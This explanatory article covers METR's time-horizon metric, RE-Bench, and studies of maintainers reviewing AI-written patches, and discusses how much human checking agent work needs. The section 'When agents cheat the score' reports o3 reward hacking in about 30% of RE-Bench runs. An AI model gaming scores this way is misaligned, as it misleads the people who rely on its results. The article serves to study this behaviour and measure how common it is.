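# What METR's measurements suggest about checking AI agents' research and code

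## Why checking matters, and how METR measures what agents can do

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a command line. Companies and open-source projects now give agents work that programmers and researchers used to do, such as fixing a bug or running an experiment and writing up the result. The agent returns work that looks finished, and someone has to decide whether to rely on it.

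In software, this decision usually starts with a pull request, a proposed change to a project submitted by an agent or a human contributor. A maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project, either merges it (accepts it into the main code) or sends it back. The maintainer can use an automatic grader, a program that scores work without human judgement, usually by running tests. This takes little effort, but it covers only what somebody thought to test. The alternative is holistic review, in which an expert judges whether the whole piece of work is fit to use. Research has no exact equivalent of merging, but anyone who receives an agent's experiment faces much the same choice between running a scoring script and going through the work.

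METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that has been independent since December 2023, has studied both kinds of judgement. It aims to inform the public about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also give it access to their models. However, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, is easier for outsiders to examine because METR publishes the data and the analysis code.

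### Checking as a cap on the gain

Suppose a programmer needs 10 hours to write a change and a colleague needs 2 hours to check it, for a total of 12 hours of people's time. If an agent writes the change instantly, the 2 hours of checking remain. The speed-up, which is the time the work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, is 12/2, or sixfold. It can't go any higher unless the checking takes less time. Computer engineers know this reasoning as Amdahl's law: the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits how much the whole job can speed up.

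The sixfold speed-up is also a generous estimate, because it assumes that the agent's change is as easy to check as a colleague's. A reviewer who knows how a colleague works can skim the routine parts. If the agent's change takes 4 hours to check, perhaps because it is longer or does things in an unfamiliar way, the speed-up falls to threefold, and if it takes 12 hours, there is no speed-up.

The example also assumes that the agent's change is good. How often an agent succeeds depends heavily on the size of the task, and METR measures this with the time horizon.

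### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, someone works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a script to do it. One eight-hour task is to make a financial testing tool run thirty times faster by writing code for graphics chips. Every task has an automatic grader.

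METR next hired professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, and timed them after asking them to work as fast as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the effect of one very slow person. This leaves out failed attempts, and on the two sets of longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no timings and used their own estimates.

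Then the models attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. The graders marked each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, the researchers set the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

The last step is a curve. For each model the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. Using the logarithm makes every doubling of task length an equal step, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 2 hours to 4. Their formula is equivalent to

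*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time for the task. The fit supplies the other two numbers. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to the FAQ in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

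The two hours are also a newcomer's time, since the people METR timed came to each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on a small set of METR's own pull requests. At that ratio, a maintainer would finish a "two-hour" task in 7 to 24 minutes. The maintainer is often also the reviewer, and a half-hour review of such a task would take them longer than doing it themselves.

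### The trend, and how firm it is

In the first results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour, compared with 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019. Over those six years, the horizon of the leading models doubled roughly every seven months. A later version of the paper gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR revised the measurement in January 2026. It enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and repaired or dropped tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, rising from 56 minutes to 60. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. METR thinks the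 new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, which lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. So some of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks.

METR's measurements were weakest for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated times for the rest, and the newest models were already solving most of the tasks in the set. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

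METR's November 2026 update addresses that problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgement. Models remain weaker at the open-ended tasks than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the leading models' horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That rate is about tenfold growth a year, compared with roughly threefold implied by the 2025 figure.

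Outsiders who have reworked METR's data are more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

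Equal steps on METR's chart may also not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for models, but above that range difficulty does rise with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A past doubling within the 2-to-30-minute range is poor evidence for how hard the next doubling will be.

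### What a 50% horizon means for the person checking

On tasks at an agent's 50% horizon, half of its attempts fail. The grader finds these failures in METR's tests, but in ordinary work a person has to find them, and the failed attempts look as finished as the successful ones.

The time lost to failures depends on whether they happen at random or always on the same jobs. In the invented example, suppose that the agent succeeds half the time on changes of that size and that the reviewer always spots a bad one. If every fresh attempt has an even chance, the reviewer will check two attempts on average before accepting one. That takes 4 hours, and the speed-up drops from sixfold to threefold. But suppose instead that the agent can always do half of these jobs and never the rest, so retrying is pointless. The reviewer spends 2 hours on every job, and people must then do half of the jobs themselves,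 which takes 12 hours each. The average is 8 hours per job, and the speed-up is only 1.5-fold.

Real agents fall between these cases. In METR's example, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A team that knew in advance which tasks the agent would always fail could avoid a lot of reviewing, but the horizon can't be used to identify them because it is an average over tasks of the same length.

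Giving the agent shorter tasks reduces the number of bad attempts, but the tasks have to be much shorter. On METR's original task set, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures copied from METR's report on the model in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 50% horizon is more than five times the 80% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six across the models they tested. Putting GPT-5's two horizons into the formula gives a β of about 0.8 (with natural logarithms), which implies success rates of 89% on ten-minute tasks, 66% on one-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks. Even on 25-minute tasks, one attempt in five is bad, and the reviewer still has to check every attempt.

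The 99% horizon would be much more useful to a reviewer, because occasional spot checks might be enough for tasks of that length. Nobody can currently measure it well. METR (2026) estimated that doing so would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If faulty tasks limited every model's score to 98%, the measured 99% horizon would be zero for all of them, however capable they were.

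METR's testing still needs human work, even with automatic grading. Testing one model involves about 1,000 runs, which in theory should take about a day but in practice takes at least one to two weeks. Some of the delay comes from equipment and tasks that break, and some from looking for reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task it was meant to measure. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the scores.

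Work inside companies may be even harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear instructions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal use of AI. For September 2026, the extrapolated 80% horizon of the leading models was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its real work. The comparison is rough because the 26.7 hours was inferred from a separate index of benchmark scores, not measured by METR. But Kwa and colleagues had already found that models do worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, than on equally long tasks that are less messy. Reviewers of everyday work should expect more failures than METR's curve predicts for tasks of the same length.

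## Scoring AI research automatically, and what the score misses

METR's time-horizon tasks include a few in machine-learning research, which METR first published in November 2024 as RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark). A program scores each task, and human experts attempted the same ones, so RE-Bench directly compares agents with people on research without needing a human judge.

### How RE-Bench works

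*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes seven tasks. Two are about speed. One is to make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing what it does, and the other is to write fast low-level code for a graphics chip. Three concern how well a language model predicts text. The first is to repair a model whose table for turning words into numbers has been scrambled. The second is to build a model without some standard operations, such as division. The third is to work out the best settings for a large training run from much smaller experiments. The last two tasks are to turn GPT-2 into a chatbot and to get GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to solve as many programming-contest problems as possible in the language Rust.

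The results come in different units, such as seconds or percentages, so the researchers put them on one scale. The solution that everyone starts from gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1:

score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

For the speed tasks, the "result" is the logarithm of the running time. Suppose the starting script takes 300 seconds and the reference solution takes 100. An agent that gets the time down to 150 seconds scores (ln 150 − ln 300) / (ln 100 − ln 300), which is 0.63. If it halves the time again, to 75 seconds, it beats the reference and scores 1.26, because scores are not capped at 1.

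METR found 61 experts through its professional network, graduate programmes and its own hiring process. They made 71 eight-hour attempts, improving on the starting solution in 82% of them and matching or beating the reference solution in 24%. The forum post *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that the experts were allowed to use AI assistance, so these are not scores for people working unaided.

The best agents of the time used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. With two hours per task, they scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The researchers divided the time into separate attempts and kept the best one, so 32 hours meant four eight-hour attempts for people but could mean 64 half-hour attempts for an agent.

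### Why a cheap score helps agents

The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. This speed matters most when testing takes no human effort. If an agent has a 5% chance of finding a very good solution in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of finding at least one is 19% in four attempts and 96% in 64. The scoring program picks out the good solution, so nobody has to look at the rest. One of the o1-preview agents wrote graphics-chip code that ran faster than any of the human experts' code.

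If a person had to spend an hour judging each attempt, reviewing the same 64 attempts would take 64 hours, twice the time the experts had for the whole task. An agent that does well by trying many times loses most of that advantage when a person has to score each attempt.

More recent evidence fits this pattern. In its June progress report, METR (2026) found that when progress is easy to verify, agents inside AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rewriting existing software, finding security flaws and making code faster. The agents were significantly weaker at work that needs strategic judgement.

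### When agents cheat the score

Selecting attempts by their score also selects those that raised the score without doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, June 2025) reports how common this reward hacking is. OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench (about 30%), including every run of one task. On HCAST, METR's larger set of software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%).

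METR thinks the difference is probably because the model could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench but usually couldn't on HCAST. This is a problem for task designers, because access to the score also lets an agent improve its work honestly.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. On a task where 30% of runs cheat independently, a batch of four contains at least one cheating run 76% of the time. If cheating produces a higher score than honest work, a cheating run wins. A surprisingly good score could therefore come from a discovery or a fault in the scoring, and someone has to read how the agent got it to find out which. They can start with the winning run and any result that beats what experts have managed, rather than reading every run.

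These rates are for a 2025 model and include only the cheating that METR detected, so they are little evidence of how often current models cheat. But they show that the same model's rate can differ more than fortyfold between two sets of tasks, so a low rate on one kind of work doesn't justify skipping the check on another.

### Messier tasks

Even a genuine score can be a poor guide to performance on ordinary research, because tasks that a program can score tend to be tidy. In the first version of their time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work harder than a test and counted how many each of their longer tasks had. They called this count messiness. The features include irreversible mistakes, limited resources, a changing environment, information that the worker has to find, and instructions that leave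 out how the work will be scored.

The average task had 3.2 of the 16 features, and none had more than 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each extra feature lowered the models' success rate by roughly 8% among tasks that take people equally long. Applying that figure to a research paper would be a guess, because writing one is messier than any task in the test.

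The researchers also split the tasks into a messier half and a cleaner half. Models did worse on the messier half, but they improved at a similar rate on both and showed no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

For someone checking an agent's work today, this result is a gap in reliability, since the agent fails more often on messy work than its horizon suggests. If performance on messy and clean work keeps improving at the same rate, the next model will have a gap too. A forecaster can treat the gap as a delay. If the horizon on messy work is a quarter of the horizon on clean work, it is two doublings behind. At METR's rate of 131 days per doubling for models released since 2023, it would reach today's horizon on clean work in about nine months.

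The delay reading assumes that the parallel trends continue into work much messier than METR tested. A program could score even the messier half of METR's tasks. It is also unclear which features make tasks hard for AI. In *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a forum writer had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate METR's HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on several factors, then compared the ratings with how hard the tasks were for AI. The writer came to think that simple, measurable properties of tasks do not easily explain what agents are good at.

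### Tasks that need judgement

By mid-2026, METR could no longer use its hardest automatically scored tasks to put an upper limit on the abilities of the best models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Before that model's release in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A scoring program would not have caught these errors, because its measure of success has already been chosen.

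METR has since used more tasks of this kind. Its September tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 included Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report (METR, 2026). The November update by Kinniment and colleagues adds tasks that lack clear, fast feedback. In one, models design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers score the designs. METR designs such evaluations itself, so its staff are well placed to say whether they would use the result.

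Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. But it also quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard that a design can reach without being worth using. In that case, the models improved over the year but still produced no designs that a reviewer could use.

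The improvement fits the idea that judgement lags behind coding and is catching up, but the evidence is weak because two verbal ratings a year apart can't show how fast judgement is improving. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. In another of METR's tasks, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

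Companies that use agents for research also have evidence of how often the agents succeed at work somebody actually wanted done. OpenAI published such figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

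The agents' success depends heavily on the type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). A reviewer at OpenAI would do better to ask what kind of task the agent had than to rely on the 46% average.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced reaching its goal of an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), it defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the 46%, because an agent can finish some tasks that would take a person days and still fail at more than half of those that would take an afternoon, particularly if the longer ones are better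 defined. People at OpenAI still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Naam uses the company figures to argue that METR's trend badly overstates what agents can do in real research. For September, he puts the leading models' extrapolated 80% horizon at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. When he matches the models on both sides, the ratios fall by about three quarters, to 33 and 41, but are still very large.

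Part of the remaining gap may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. If OpenAI's task lengths refer to its own researchers, who know the code and the project, the same job counts as much shorter than it would for the newcomers METR times. If the 5-to-18-fold difference in time between contractors and maintainers on METR's own pull requests also held at OpenAI, a 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold. That ratio comes from few tasks, so it can't establish how much of the gap this explains, but it is large enough that the 33-fold figure can't be taken as a pure measure of how much harder real work is.

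In an addendum, Naam takes up another objection, that some real tasks are impossible. Researchers give agents experiments that can't work and bugs that nobody can reproduce, whereas test designers remove such tasks. Suppose 15% of the delegated tasks are impossible and the agent completes 90% of the others, however short they are. Its overall success rate is then 76.5%, which is below the 80% mark. An 80% horizon is therefore very sensitive to impossible tasks, much more so than a 50% horizon.

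OpenAI's own figures suggest that success in real work may fall off more gradually with task length than it does in METR's tests. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, roughly ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. In METR's tests the ratio was four to six. If the two OpenAI figures describe similar agents, short tasks fail more often than METR's curve predicts, and a manager who gives agents smaller jobs will gain less reliability than METR's results imply, whether the cause is impossible tasks, vague requests or missing context.

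Naam's point about growth is harder to answer. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If that continued, performance on real work would fall further behind, and it would be wrong to interpret the messiness results as a delay. But four months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex work. If researchers give better agents harder tasks of the same length, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the agents improve.

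METR has said that its more expensive tasks come closer to OpenAI's figures than its original ones do, which suggests that at least some of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. METR's tasks are selected differently from real work. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR had already acknowledged that it mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two.

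### Grading by hand, and whether models can do the grading

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded models' work by hand instead of scoring it automatically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and judged the results against what it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

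The two models score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index, so the index did not reveal a 17-point difference in the quality of their work. In his comparison, Naam uses the same index to extrapolate METR's horizons, but an index that does not show such a difference is a shaky basis for estimating either model's horizon.

Epoch's graders found that the models reached a contractor's level in one case, when two Claude models analysed a data center. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. Even when scores average 82%, a report can put the wrong findings at the top, and a reviewer has to go back through the evidence to discover that.

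Having another model do this part would save a lot of reviewing. Epoch's results are discouraging, since the models preferred their own output to better work by people. TASTE, by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), tests this more directly by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for humans, according to the researchers.

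With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about ten points either way, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The human figure of 77% means that experts disagree about research proposals nearly a quarter of the time, so a team that keeps people in charge of this choice should still expect some reviewers to reject work that others would have accepted.

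## Judging whether code that passes its tests is fit to merge

In two METR studies, much of the code that passed automatic tests was not good enough for a maintainer to merge.

### Eighteen issues, one agent

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, covers 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) in two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of about 8 million lines, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. METR took them from its 2025 trial of whether AI saves experienced developers time, so it knew that the projects' own developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

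The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple set-up. When it finished, METR ran tests written by the person who made the original change. The agent never saw these tests, so it couldn't tailor its code to them. METR discarded several runs in which the agent found the human's finished change online. The agent passed all the tests in 38% of the remaining runs (±19 percentage points), which is close to the rate expected from its time horizon of about an hour.

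METR's staff then picked one run at random for each of 15 issues and judged whether a maintainer could merge it without substantial extra work. None of the 15 met that standard. The staff looked for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 (100%) | 1 (25%) |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 (91%) | 4 (100%) |
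| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 that needed it (89%) | 3 (75%) |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 (73%) | 3 (75%) |
| Other poor code quality | 7 (64%) | 2 (50%) |

Every submission had at least three of these problems. Apart from problems with the core function, the submissions that passed had about the same rates of problems as those that failed.

One issue called for a function that extracts part of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them. A family emoji looks like one character, but a computer stores it as several joined together, and JavaScript's built-in function can cut it in the middle. The agent's version passed the human author's 26 test cases, and METR considered it functionally identical to the human version. But the agent had written its own character-counting code when the library already had a function for that, and had added redundant checks.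 Its submission also had inadequate tests and documentation, and formatting errors. Users of the function would notice none of this, but the maintainers would have to keep two pieces of counting code correct instead of one.

METR estimated that this submission needed 15 minutes of repair. The average was 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests and 42 minutes for all 15, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed. Passing the tests was a useful sign, since submissions that passed needed roughly half as much repair as those that failed. But 26 minutes is a third of the 1.3 hours the original work took on average, so the speed-up could not exceed threefold even if reading the submission took no time. These are rough estimates by METR's staff, who compared each submission with the human version but did not carry out the repairs. The issues the agent solved may also have been shorter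 than average, in which case the repair would be more than a third of the original work.

The evidence that passing code is unfit to merge comes from only four submissions. If half of all passing submissions were fit to merge, a random sample of four would contain no fit ones about 6% of the time. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and strict standards. A team writing a script for its own use might have accepted some of the same code.

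### What maintainers decided

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which active maintainers made the decisions. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets an issue's description and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its change. METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, who together covered 95 of the issues.

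The maintainers reviewed 296 submissions from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR mixed in 47 golden patches, the human-written changes that the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers where any submission came from. The changes were small, with the golden patches altering about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the August study.

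The maintainers accepted only 68% of the golden patches. If they turn down a third of the work that their own projects merged, some of their rejections of AI work must be noise too. METR corrected for this by dividing:

corrected rate = share of the model's submissions accepted / share of golden patches accepted

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's submissions, the model therefore scores 0.34/0.68, or 50%. The test results need no correction, because every golden patch passes the tests.

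The models' pass rate on the tests was on average 24 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate after the correction, and 35 points higher without it. These gaps imply that out of 100 attempts, about 58 passed the tests and maintainers would have merged about 23, or about 33 after the correction. METR summarizes the result as maintainers not merging roughly half of the submissions that pass.

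The gap is also large when METR converts it into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and about 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers. At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, that difference equals about a year of progress. These horizons are less reliable than METR's usual ones because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified vary little in length.

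### How far to trust the correction

Dividing by 68% gives the right answer if maintainers reject good AI work exactly as often as golden patches and never accept bad work. Suppose they accept 10% of unfit submissions by mistake. Then an acceptance rate of 34% means that 41% of the submissions were fit to merge, not the 50% that dividing by 68% gives. The correction could also be too small. The golden patches were already part of the projects, so maintainers may have recognised some and accepted them with less scrutiny, which would make 68% too high.

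The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Within that margin, the score of the model in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. The uncorrected gap of 35 points does not depend on the golden patches, but using it means assuming that every rejection was deserved.

The 68% also means that expert review is itself unreliable. A team that treats one maintainer's refusal as proof of bad code could reject nearly a third of its good changes. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated the average golden patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable. Some of it may also have arisen because the maintainers were looking at old issues, and a project's standards can change after it merges something.

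### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some submissions passed the tests but did not solve the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were too long or did not follow the project's conventions.

The reasons submissions failed changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing submissions that did not work properly. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was little higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were less serious, because more submissions failed for poor code quality and fewer for failing the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

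OpenAI's GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, but this didn't show in its test results. Its time horizon was slightly longer than Claude Opus 4's when measured by tests (39 minutes against 35), but shorter when measured by maintainers' judgments (2 minutes against 4). A team choosing between the two by test score would have picked GPT-5, even though maintainers accepted its code less readily.

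METR also asked whether the gap is growing. If it is, each new model's test score will overstate its usefulness by more than the last one's did. Across the five models, the acceptance rate improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so this could easily be chance. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference in yearly improvement fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The gap widened at Sphinx and pytest and narrowed at scikit-learn.

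The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger, because METR found one at all three projects. The gap ranged from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed for pytest, so that person's strictness could explain the difference just as well as anything about the project.

### What the agents did not get to do

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments, revises the change and submits it again. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. But the maintainer has to review the code again after each round of feedback.

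Two of the study's conditions may have affected the number of rejections in opposite ways. The maintainers worked without the projects' automated checks, which normally catch formatting errors and broken code before a person looks. With those checks running, an agent could have fixed some faults on its own. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which affected 14 of the 15 submissions in the August study. Under the projects' normal rules, they might have rejected more.

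The models are also old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year behind current models, and code quality improved more than anything else between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The finding that half of passing submissions are unfit to merge is therefore a poor estimate for an agent in December 2026, but it is better evidence that a test score alone can't be used to estimate that share.

### When the tests are wrong

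Good work can also fail the tests. METR counted every submission that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, it showed maintainers 31 failing submissions covering 27 issues, and found one issue where a valid fix had failed. With so few cases, the true share of such issues could be as high as 19%, which would shrink the 24-point gap by a third to a half.

OpenAI's audit in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found many more faulty tests. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six software engineers review each one. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that the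 issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the task description did not ask for. The original change behind one of these tasks fixed three bugs, but the description given to the model covers only one.

The audited tasks were hard cases rather than a random sample, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark as flawed, gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10%.

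OpenAI also found that the leading models had seen some of the tasks in training and could reproduce golden patches from memory. A model can therefore pass an unfair test because it remembers the required name, so passing is weak evidence of how it would handle a new issue.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little that incomplete work passes. The best models' pass rate had reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks.

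An overly strict test fails some good work, so a failed submission is worth a second look when the test checks for something that wasn't in the request. A weak test lets incomplete work through, and a reviewer will notice only by comparing the code with the original request.

### What could shrink the gap

Better elicitation (the prompting, tools and retries used to get a model's best performance) is the cheapest option. Epoch AI re-ran key models on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after a major upgrade to its set-up, and their scores rose significantly. METR's maintainers had reviewed submissions from before that upgrade. However, a higher test score doesn't guarantee more mergeable code, and instructions alone may not be enough. In the August study, METR told the agent to run any formatting checks the project had, but 11 of the 15 submissions still had formatting or typing errors.

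AI reviewers could do some of the checking. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had agents inspect the suspicious tasks and run their tests, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each task independently. For the kinds of fault that the agent-assisted review flagged, the engineers' judgements overlapped in 74% of cases. But the engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. If that carries over to ordinary code review, AI reviewers will be least helpful when the tests are weak.

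Results from security work are more favourable. Anthropic reported in May 2026 on 1,752 flaws that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found in open-source code and rated as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical. A maintainer acting on such reports would waste time on about one in ten. The figures do not show how many flaws the model missed, which a maintainer would need to know before relying on a report that finds no flaws.

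Many of the faults that get past tests are logic bugs, in which a program runs without crashing but breaks a rule it should follow. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. So a team may not need an elaborate system to get some benefit from an AI reviewer.

### Machine-checked proofs

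Unlike a test, which tries particular inputs, a proof can cover every input of a given kind. Proofs about software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

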